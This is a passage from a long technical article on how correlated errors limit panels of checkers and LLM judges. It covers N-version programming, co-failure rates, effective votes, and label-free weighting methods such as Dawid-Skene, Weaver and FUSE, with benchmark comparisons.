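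Adding checkers can make accepted outputs less reliable. Suppose again that 5% of outputs are correct, and that the checkers accept correct outputs independently. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is 19% with one checker, 28% when two must agree, and 16% when ten must agree. Few correct outputs pass all ten checkers, but the wrong outputs in the blind spot always do. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and the testing of prime numbers for cryptography. It finds that even a small chance of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. Some analyses of the cryptographic tests had ignored that chance and understated the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

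### Independently written programs

Software engineers met this problem long before LLM judges existed. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately from one specification, and the system compares the outputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that cheap AI-written code has led people to try it again. Some early systems used a form of unanimity. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed for too long. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

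The expected benefit depended on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

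Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Every fault that a preliminary analysis found in more than one program involved students from both universities, so shared teaching cannot easily explain these faults. For instance, several students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero.

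Majority voting would have greatly reduced failures in this experiment, though the experiment is often cited against voting. A program picked at random failed on about 700 tests in a million. If three programs were picked at random, at least two of them would fail together on about 37 tests in a million, on average, so majority voting would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one test in a million, so its failure rate was some 30 times higher than under independence. Knight and Leveson caution that they tested a single small problem, and that their result does not mean the method never works.

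### Why separate work fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let *θ* be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability *θ*². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

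(mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The first term is the value under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. In Eckhardt and Lee's coin example, *θ* is 0.4 under one of two equally likely conditions and 0.6 under the other. Each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

The discrepancy is small for two coins but grows quickly when failures are rare and concentrated. In one of their hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and the hardest inputs cause one program in ten to fail. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Because the inputs vary in difficulty, it takes 17.

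Uneven difficulty can also reverse Condorcet's conclusion. Suppose each checker is right 90% of the time on 60% of the questions and 35% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 68%, the same as in the first example. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote if the checkers err independently on each question.

| Number of checkers | All questions equally hard | Some questions harder |
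|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 76% | 70% |
| 9 | 87% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 60% |

On the harder questions, most checkers are wrong, so a larger panel makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Three checkers are slightly better than one, but nine are slightly worse. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in some of their cases, where adding programs beyond an ideal number did harm.

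Condorcet's theorem assumes that checkers are both competent and independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that these two assumptions are in tension, and this example shows one way that can happen. The checkers are competent over all questions taken together, but they aren't independent, because they tend to fail on the same ones. They are independent if we consider each question separately, but then they aren't competent on every question.

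Differences in which inputs are hard for each checker can have the opposite effect. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods and finds that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. To adapt the coin example, suppose that one method fails 40% of the time on the first kind of input and 60% on the second, and another method has these rates reversed. Two programs, one written by each method, both fail 24% of the time, which is less often than if their failures were independent. A panel therefore gains most from checkers that tend to fail on different inputs. Checkers built by different people or companies may still fail on the same ones.

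### The effective number of votes

Shared mistakes reduce the information a panel of checkers provides. A common way to measure this loss is to use the variance of an average to calculate how many independent checkers would provide as much information as the panel.

Record each checker's result on an item as 1 if it errs and 0 if it does not. Suppose that every checker's record has the same variance, *σ*², and that every pair of records has the same correlation, *φ*. Independent checkers have a correlation of 0, and checkers that always err together have a correlation of 1. The average of *k* such records has variance

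[*kσ*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*φσ*²] / *k*² = *σ*²[1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*] / *k*.

The first term in the brackets comes from the *k* individual checkers and the second from the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs. With *n* independent checkers, the variance would be *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*].

As *k* grows, the equivalent number of independent checkers approaches 1/*φ*. If the correlation *φ* is 0.25, nine checkers are worth three independent ones, 99 are worth 3.9, and no number of checkers is worth more than four.

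*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to a panel of nine LLM judges, using the average correlation across all pairs, and finds that they are worth about two independent votes. Because the effective number of votes doesn't measure accuracy, Kohli also simulated how often the answer with the most votes would be right if the judges voted independently. On one task, where the judges averaged about 68% accuracy, the simulation gave about 94%. This is higher than the 87% in the first example mainly because the task had three possible answers, so wrong votes were split between two of them and the right answer could win with fewer than five votes.

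### What average correlation misses

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could capture how programs fail together, and the blind-spot example shows why. On wrong outputs, the correlation between any two of those checkers is 4/9, so even an unlimited panel is worth only 2.25 independent votes. Even that figure overstates the panel's value. Two independent checkers would both accept 4% of wrong outputs, so a panel worth 2.25 votes should accept slightly less, but this one accepts 10%.

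Chen gives a starker example, with two panels of three checkers, A, B and C. For each panel, there are four equally likely cases:

| Case | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody is wrong | All three are wrong |
| 2 | A and B are wrong | Only A is wrong |
| 3 | A and C are wrong | Only B is wrong |
| 4 | B and C are wrong | Only C is wrong |

In both panels, each checker is wrong in two cases out of four. Any two checkers are both wrong in exactly one case out of four, as independent checkers would be. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, so the formula counts each panel as three full votes. But the three checkers in the first panel are never all wrong together, while those in the second are all wrong in one case out of four. Three fully independent checkers would all be wrong in one case out of eight.

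The two panels also differ under a majority vote, which is right in one case out of four with the first and three out of four with the second. Someone who knew only the individual error rates and the correlations could not tell which panel she had.

The problem gets worse as panels grow. Chen compares a blind spot with a standard statistical model in which one hidden factor, such as difficulty, makes all the checkers more likely to fail but never certain to. With two checkers, both models predict the same rate of joint failure if they are matched to the same error rates and correlation. As more checkers join, the standard model's predicted probability that all of them fail falls towards zero, while the true rate never falls below the size of the blind spot. Models of many borrowers defaulting at once have a similar weakness.

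### The ceiling set by joint failure

The quantity that correlations cannot supply is the *co-failure rate*, *β*, the share of items on which every member of a panel is wrong. It puts a limit on any system that returns one of its members' answers:

accuracy ≤ 1 − *β*.

The limit holds because a system that returns one of its members' answers must be wrong when every member is wrong. It covers majority and weighted votes, *routers*, which choose one model for each question, and *cascades*, which use a cheap model first and switch to a stronger one when the first answer seems uncertain. Chen credits the idea to earlier work by Ludmila Kuncheva on combining classifiers. A system that writes a new answer from its members' drafts can exceed the limit, because it may produce a correct answer that none of them gave.

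The same reasoning shows how much a panel could improve on its best member. Suppose the best member is wrong on 150 questions out of 1,000, and everyone else is also wrong on 50 of those. Better selection could correct at most the other 100, raising accuracy from 85% to 95%. A real system may not get close to this ceiling. In Chen's first panel, *β* is zero, so the ceiling is 100%, but a majority vote is right only 25% of the time.

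Chen proposes estimating *β* before building anything. A developer gives every model the same sample of questions, counts those that all of them get wrong, and calculates the lowest statistically plausible value of *β*. This puts an upper limit on the possible gain, and if that limit is less than the cost of running several models, the project is not worth starting. Grading the sample still requires correct answers, although Chen describes the test as "labels-free".

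## Weighting checkers by how reliable they are

Equal votes waste information when some checkers are much better than others. Suppose one checker is right 90% of the time, four others are right 60% of the time, and all five err independently. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best checker alone. On a yes/no question with no prior reason to favour either answer, the good checker's verdict has 9 to 1 odds of being right, and each weak checker's has 1.5 to 1. Odds from independent checkers multiply, so if all four weak checkers disagree with the good one, their combined odds are only about 5 to 1. The good checker's verdict is still more likely to be right, and at least six weak checkers would have to disagree with it to outweigh it.

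Acceptances and rejections from the same checker can also deserve different weights. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by *t*/*f*, the ratio of the true and false positive rates, while a rejection multiplies them by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*). For example, a checker that looks only for mistakes in unit conversions might accept 99% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones. Its acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.1, but its rejection divides them by ten.

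To use these formulas, a developer needs each checker's error rates, which are easy to estimate with plenty of labelled answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that weights learned from a full set of labels beat a plain average by up to 11.2 percentage points. When they had labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates without knowing any of the right answers. The method can start by treating the majority verdict on each item as the truth and measuring how often each rater disagrees with it. Weighting the raters by these error rates gives a better guess at the truth, which in turn gives better error rates. The procedure, called expectation-maximisation (EM), repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

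A small example shows why agreement contains this information. Suppose three independent checkers answer yes/no questions, and each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. Let *c* be twice a checker's accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. Two checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so twice their rate of agreement, minus one, equals the product of their *c* values.

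| Pair | Agreement | Twice agreement, minus one |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 58% | 0.16 |
| B and C | 56% | 0.12 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves the square of A's value: 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. A's value is therefore 0.8, which means A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C.

Three checkers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would agree exactly as often as three with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, so the method works only if we can assume that most checkers are better than chance. It also relies on checkers erring independently, and it can go badly wrong if they don't. Suppose B and C are each right 60% of the time but always give the same answer, while A is right 90% of the time and errs independently of them. A agrees with each of them 58% of the time, and they agree with each other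 100% of the time. The method would then estimate B and C's accuracy at 100% and A's at only 58%.

### Weaver

Weaver applies the same idea to 33 open LLM judges and reward models. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver chose one of them in five steps:

1. It rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1, because reward models use different scales.
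2. It turns each score into a vote to accept or reject. A small set of labelled questions, about 1% of the total, helps set the cut-off.
3. It drops verifiers whose votes are too lopsided. If roughly 20–80% of the answers are correct, for example, it removes any verifier that accepts less than 20% or more than 80% of them.
4. It estimates the remaining verifiers' error rates from how often each pair votes the same way.
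5. It calculates the probability that each answer is correct, given all the votes, and selects the answer with the highest probability.

The fourth step assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once we know whether an answer is correct, one verifier's vote reveals nothing more about another's. If *p* is the share of correct answers, two verifiers should then both accept an answer with probability

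*pt*₁*t*₂ + (1 − *p*)*f*₁*f*₂.

Weaver takes *p* from the labelled questions, counts how often each pair of verifiers agrees, and searches for the values of *t* and *f* that best fit the counts for all pairs.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report these averages over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge:

| Way of choosing an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
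| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common of the 100 answers (majority voting) | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Oracle verifier | 91.9% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that was much stronger than Llama, scored 86.7% with one attempt per question.

The table makes plain averaging look worse than it is, because the 69.1% comes from ten reward models that did well on a general leaderboard, while Weaver used all 33 verifiers. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) averaged the full set on the same data, with a mean of about 82% across the four benchmarks. They also reran Weaver's code, reported several typos in its published tables, and got 64.1% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond instead of 72.1%. With that correction, Weaver averages about 86%, slightly below o3-mini, and its lead over plain averaging shrinks from nearly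 19 points to about three. Weaver's own paper also compares the two methods using the same verifiers, and there the lead ranges from 2.4 to 10.1 points.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding verifiers helped less and less. Going from one verifier to 15, starting with the most accurate, improved on the best one alone by at most 8.5%. They attribute the levelling off to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions.

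They also trained a small model, with about 400 million parameters, to predict Weaver's combined score. It kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for verification by 99.97%. They trained and tested it on questions from the same benchmarks, so a developer with a different kind of question would probably have to run the full panel on those questions to train a new small model.

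### What Weaver needs to know in advance

Weaver needs labels for the answers to one per cent of the questions. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, that is five questions with 100 answers each, or 500 labels. A program can easily produce these by comparing every answer with an answer key. Research proposals and legal advice have no answer key, so somebody would have to grade 500 of them.

Weaver's average fell to 79.0% when a fixed cut-off of 0.5 replaced the one based on these labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also used labels to choose the panel, leaving out reward models that ranked answers no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions.

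Weaver has an optional step that groups questions by difficulty and estimates the verifiers' error rates separately for each group, which makes sense because verifiers do worse on hard questions. But according to the appendix, the grouping uses the true share of correct answers to each question, which nobody would know in practice. It is unclear whether the main result depends on this step. In one appendix table, Weaver reaches the published 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, only with two difficulty groups, and scores 88.4% without them. Another table lists 90.2% with no groups.

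The independence assumption is also doubtful. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between two verifiers' scores. Lee and colleagues looked at correct and wrong answers separately and found large correlations between reward models, some positive and some negative. Both findings can be true, because positive and negative correlations cancel in an average.

Weaver closes much less of the gap when the generator is weak. With answers from Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 70.0%, compared with 97.4% for an oracle. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate that gap, but on MATH-500, which has no multiple-choice questions, Weaver still scored only 80.0%, compared with the oracle's 99.2%.

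### Doing without labels

Lee and colleagues' own method, also called FUSE, uses no labels. They had first tried an existing label-free method from 2015, but it did worse than plain averaging in seven of ten settings. They blamed its independence assumptions, so they designed FUSE to make those assumptions closer to true before relying on them.

FUSE does this by choosing the cut-offs that turn scores into votes. Covariance measures how far two verifiers' votes rise and fall together, and there is a similar measure for three verifiers. If the verifiers in every group of three are conditionally independent, dividing the three-way figure for verifiers *i*, *j* and *k* by the two-way figure for *i* and *j* gives a number that depends only on *k*, so it should be the same for any choice of *i* and *j*. If it varies a lot, the verifiers are not independent. FUSE looks for cut-offs that make it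 vary as little as possible, although a small variation does not prove independence.

FUSE then estimates each verifier's error rates from the pairs and triples. It also uses the triples to work out what share of the answers is correct, which Weaver has to learn from labels. For each answer, FUSE calculates the probability that it is correct from every trio of verifiers and averages the results. Finally, it fits a weighted combination of the original scores to those averages and selects the highest-scoring answer.

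On the Weaver data, FUSE beat plain averaging in all ten settings. With the 70B generator, it roughly matched Weaver. With the 8B generator, it scored higher than Weaver on MATH-500 (83.9% against 74.8%) but lower on GPQA (40.5% against 47.1%).

Two newer experiments show when weighting matters. In one, seven verifiers chose among 50 answers by Gemini 3 Pro to each of 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. In the other, nine open models chose among 50 answers to each of 123 olympiad problems.

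| Way of choosing an answer | Humanity's Last Exam | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer | 52.1% | 53.3% |
| Best single verifier, known in hindsight | 53.5% | 59.7% |
| Plain average | 51.4% | 63.8% |
| Weaver | 51.2% | 62.1% |
| FUSE | 54.3% | 63.8% |

The olympiad verifiers were about equally accurate and their errors were close to independent, so equal weights were nearly ideal. Methods that learned weights from a few labels did slightly worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, both plain averaging and Weaver did worse than picking an answer at random, and FUSE narrowly came first. Lee and colleagues had kept only questions with at least one correct answer among the 50, so an oracle would have scored 100%. FUSE gained about two of the 48 points available.

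Using labels from the wrong kind of question can give worse results than using no labels. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from five benchmarks and gave Weaver labels from only one of them, GPQA. With the 8B generator, Weaver scored 58.4%, plain averaging 64.2% and FUSE 65.2%. A developer who has an answer key for easy questions and wants to check hard ones faces a similar mismatch.

### Many narrow checks

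All these methods start with whatever verifiers are available. In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) instead made their own by giving two inexpensive models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, 20 different sets of instructions. One verifier might check the mathematics step by step, while another looks for errors in unit conversions. Each verifier decides whether to approve an answer, and the answer with the most approvals is selected, with every approval counting equally.

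They chose among 16 answers from each of eight generators on four benchmarks. Their method beat taking the most common answer in 25 of the 32 combinations, tied in one and lost in six. Five of the six losses were on answers by GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. Weaker generators gained the most, such as Mistral-7B, which improved from 46% to 59% on programming exercises.

Although the votes are equal, the method still uses labels. For each benchmark, Lifshitz and colleagues used 64 to 100 questions with known answers to choose which of the 20 verifiers to keep, which amounts to giving the others a weight of zero. Keeping all 20 instead lowered scores by zero to four points on the two benchmarks where they tested it.

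Using verifiers with different instructions seems to help more than asking the same verifier repeatedly. A varied panel beat repeated calls to its best member in seven of eight comparisons, but mostly by small margins, and half of the comparisons used only 100 questions. Lee and colleagues explain that repetition adds so little because averaging many verdicts from one verifier removes its random variation but leaves its usual verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. Different instructions may not be enough, though. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried the method using Llama 3.3 70B for every check, it averaged 71.6%, slightly below majority voting.

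Equal votes also work poorly for narrow checks. In one of Lifshitz and colleagues' examples, the verifier for unit conversions approves a wrong solution because the problem contains no units to convert. Its approval counts as much as one from a verifier that worked through the whole solution.

### Modelling dependence directly

Another approach is to estimate how checkers depend on each other. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, by Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, adapts a model that physicists developed to describe how atoms in a magnet influence their neighbours. The adapted model has a term for each judge's own tendencies and a term for how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree. An EM procedure estimates these terms without labels.

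The pattern of agreement can matter more than the number of votes. Suppose two judges usually agree when the right answer is no and usually disagree when it is yes. If both vote yes, their agreement is evidence for no, and it can outweigh the votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove an extreme version of this by constructing panels in which every judge, taken alone, is no better than a coin toss. Any method that assumes the judges are independent gets no information from their votes, but a method that uses the pattern of agreement approaches perfect accuracy as the panel grows.

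Real judges are less peculiar, but the method still helped. With ten models from four companies, it gave these accuracies:

| Task | Judges assumed independent | Same dependence for both answers | Separate dependence for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of search results | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxic content | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Quality of summaries | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

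Most of the gain came from modelling dependence between judges at all. Letting the dependence differ with the right answer raised the score by about a point on two tasks and lowered it by half a point on the third. With ten judges, the most detailed version has 90 pair terms to estimate, two for each of the 45 pairs, so it needs more data. It also models judges only in pairs, so it could not distinguish Chen's two panels of three, whose pairwise figures were identical.

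### A panel that solves the question itself

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) used an unweighted vote to select among 12 candidate answers that Qwen3-235B wrote to each question. Four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each answered the question without seeing the candidates or judging any answer, and the panel's most common answer determined which candidate was selected.

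| Way of choosing an answer | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model scores its own candidates | 93.2% | 62.2% | 26.3% |
| Most common of the 12 candidates | 95.2% | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| Panel of four | 96.6% | 72.6% | 35.9% |
| Oracle verifier | 98.6% | 79.1% | 53.0% |

The panel also did slightly better than the best of four trained reward models on MATH-500 and GPQA, though neither difference was statistically significant. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the panel and the oracle both scored 56.7%.

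That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the panel scored 70.0% when it answered the AIME problems directly instead of choosing among Qwen's candidates. It could solve more of the problems than Qwen had solved in 12 attempts, so recognising Qwen's correct answers was comparatively easy. The method therefore offers little help with questions that the panel cannot solve. Some of the scores are also oddly low. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and smaller model, got 42.3% on GPQA Diamond with a single attempt in Lee and colleagues' data, so something in Liu's set-up may have lowered Qwen's scores.

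Liu argues that the panel works because its members make different mistakes. Errors correlated at 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. To check that the gain did not come only from stronger members, Liu compared panels of equal size and average accuracy. The panels of distinct models still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME.

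A formula predicts the panel's accuracy from the members' average accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and how often members that are wrong give the same wrong answer. Across seven benchmarks, its predictions were off by about three percentage points on average. The largest miss was on the 2025 AIME problems, where it predicted 53.1% and the panel scored 43.3%. The formula also gives a lower bound on undetectable errors, in which the whole panel agrees on one wrong answer. These errors occurred on 0.4% of questions in MATH-500, 3.0% in GPQA and 14.3% in MMLU-Pro. Choosing an answer this way requires no labels, but a developer needs some to measure the formula's inputs.

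Equal votes work here partly because the four models are all strong. Liu acknowledges that when members differ greatly in ability, the panel does not beat its strongest member. But a developer without labels may not know which member is strongest.

### Judges that rarely reject anything

Weighting has limited benefit if nearly every judge accepts nearly everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had each model judge all the feedback. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling feedback from five of the models, adding to existing labels for a sixth. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

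The researchers estimated what share of each model's feedback was valid. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points for one model. A majority vote reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, and to 4.8 after the researchers repaired many verdicts that were missing or in the wrong format. A *minority veto*, which rejects feedback if any four of the 14 judges reject it, reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. The researchers needed the human labels to find that four was the best number.

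A checker can estimate the average well while judging individual items poorly. The veto accepted 95.5% of valid feedback and rejected 30.9% of invalid feedback. For a model with 930 valid items and 70 invalid ones, it would accept about 888 of the valid items and 48 of the invalid ones. The resulting estimate, that 94% of the feedback is valid, is very close to the true 93%, even though the veto accepted more than two thirds of the invalid feedback. The estimate is close because the roughly 42 valid items rejected nearly offset the 48 invalid items accepted.

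No voting rule could have caught every invalid item, because more than a quarter of them passed all 14 judges. If each judge had independently accepted 80% of invalid items, only about 4% would have passed all 14.

Jain and colleagues therefore tried to correct the estimate instead of the votes. As in Collot and colleagues' formula, the share of a model's feedback that a judge accepts depends on the share that is valid, *g*, and on the judge's *t* and *f*. With 14 models judging each other, this gives 196 observed acceptance rates and 42 unknowns (*g*, *t* and *f* for each model). A regression finds the values that best fit the observed rates while staying close to the human labels where these exist.

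Without human labels, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 points on average. Raising every model's *g* and adjusting the judges' rates to compensate leaves the predicted acceptance rates unchanged, so one cannot tell from the data alone which values are right. With labels for one model's feedback, the regression did about as well as the best vote, and its error on the sixth model was 1.2 points when it had labels for the other five.

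That figure is an average over six tests, whereas the veto's 2.8 points is the largest of six errors, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The six models were also similar enough that guessing each one matched the average of the other five, without consulting any judge, would have been off by 2.3 points on average.

The regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it assesses, but Zhou and colleagues found that in mathematics, verifiers accepted more of a strong generator's wrong answers than of a weak one's. If the same is true of feedback on programs, labels from older models would make a new, stronger model look better than it is. Even with a perfect estimate of *g*, a teacher would know only how much of the feedback is wrong, not which comments to remove.

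## Why different checkers make the same mistakes

Weighting checkers by their reliability helps little if most of them are wrong about the same items. Kohli measured how often this happens in a panel of nine LLM judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "A man is playing the guitar" contradicts "The man is asleep". A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. In the other tests, the judges assessed a second collection of sentence pairs, chose between two explanations of an event, and chose between two chatbot answers.

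| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Shortfall against independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI, the main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 points |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 points |
| Likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 points |
| Better chatbot answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 6.8 points |

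The average judge was right 67.5% of the time on the main test. The panel was 4.5 points better than that, but only 0.2 points better than its best judge. All nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong about fewer than one pair.

Eckhardt and Lee attributed such overlaps to some items being harder than others. Kohli's simulation allowed for this by giving each judge separate error rates for pairs on which people disagreed a little, somewhat or a lot, but this explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. However, disagreement among people measures how hard a pair is for people. A pair that nearly everyone finds obvious could still be hard for language models, and it would then be a hard item for them in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

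Some of the answers counted as shared mistakes may not be wrong. Of the 51 pairs, 36 came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most, and only five came from the third on which they disagreed least. For 22 of the pairs, no label had the support of even half the annotators. On average, 35% of people had given the answer that Kohli counted as the panel's error.

Kohli also estimates that human panels contain between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three tests with human labels, about twice as many as the nine models. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random from each item's 100. The comparison favours people because the most common of those 100 labels was correct by definition, so the human crowd as a whole could never be wrong, whereas all nine models could be.

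### Could better weighting have helped?

Other ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. Dawid and Skene's method did so on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on the main test to 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy raised the main result only to 72.2%. The 11% maximum excludes a method that also used the correlations between judges. Kohli left it out because its results were unstable. It recovered 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

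Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges and not in how one combines them. The test of weighting was weak, though, because the judges' accuracies on the main test ranged only from 64% to 72%. A larger group of judges therefore always outweighed a smaller one, and the weights could change the result only in the 11 ties. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have recovered 46% of the shortfall on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. A developer would need labels to find that judge, just as they would to weight judges by accuracy.

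### When every model is wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

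One attractive wrong option can mislead much of a panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Models that fail on the same question do not always choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in one comparison got the same 160 questions wrong on MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 questions. Each of the 160 had nine wrong options, and if the models had picked among these at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from 23% to 100%, so the models' answers were spread about as widely as random picks on some questions,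 while on others every model chose the same wrong answer.

Chen measured the co-failure rate for up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This rate limits what any vote can achieve.

| Test | Questions every model got wrong | Co-failure rate | Compared with the standard model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (67 models) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 2.5 times as high |
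| Harder mathematics (67 models) | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 8.3 times as high |
| Programming contests (18 models) | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 3.1 times as high |
| GPQA science, multiple choice (52 models) | 0 of 130 | 0% | – |
| GPQA science, free answers | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | – |

The predictions come from the standard model with one hidden factor, which Chen fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models. It predicts a co-failure rate of 2.1% for MATH-500, and a version that gives each pair its own correlation predicts 2.3%. As Chen's theory implies, the prediction falls further below the true rate as the pool grows. The gap also depends heavily on how correlation is measured. With a common but unsuitable measure, the true rate on MATH-500 looked 32 times as high as the prediction.

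These ratios depend on very few questions. The result for MATH-500 is consistent with a true rate from 3% to 8%, and the excess over the prediction is about ten questions. A wrong entry in the answer key would look the same as a shared blind spot, because every model that solved the problem correctly would be marked wrong. A few such entries could explain a good part of the excess.

The format of the GPQA questions greatly affected how often all the models failed together. With the options visible, at least one model was right on each question. Without them, every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. Chen concludes that the format matters more than the subject, but much of the difference may come from lucky guesses, since 52 models guessing independently among four options would almost never all be wrong. One model's lucky guess does not help a panel that votes, so a low co-failure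 rate on a multiple-choice test can make a panel look more capable than it is. Five LLM judges graded the free-form answers, and their mistakes may have affected the number of shared failures.

### Twenty-five answers and five voting rules

Sampling one model repeatedly is a simpler way to collect votes than building a panel. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether either approach makes answers more truthful when no program can check them. Five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters answered each yes/no question 25 times. The researchers combined the answers within each model and across all five, using five rules:

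- choose the most common answer;
- choose the answer with the highest stated confidence;
- weight each vote by its stated confidence;
- weight each vote by how popular the model expects the answer to be;
- choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one with more votes than the models predicted.

The last rule is meant to find the right answer when only a minority knows it. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say "yes", but on average they expect 92% to say so. "No" gets 20% of the votes instead of the expected 8%, so the rule correctly chooses "no". It works when the people who know the answer also realise that most others don't.

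None of the rules consistently beat a single answer, and rules that helped on one set of questions often hurt on another. But modest gains could have gone undetected, because three of the four sets had 100 questions each, and chance can easily shift a score on 100 questions by eight points. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, the most common of 25 answers from GPT-OSS-20B was right 80% of the time, compared with 74% for a single answer. The other four models gained about two points or less.

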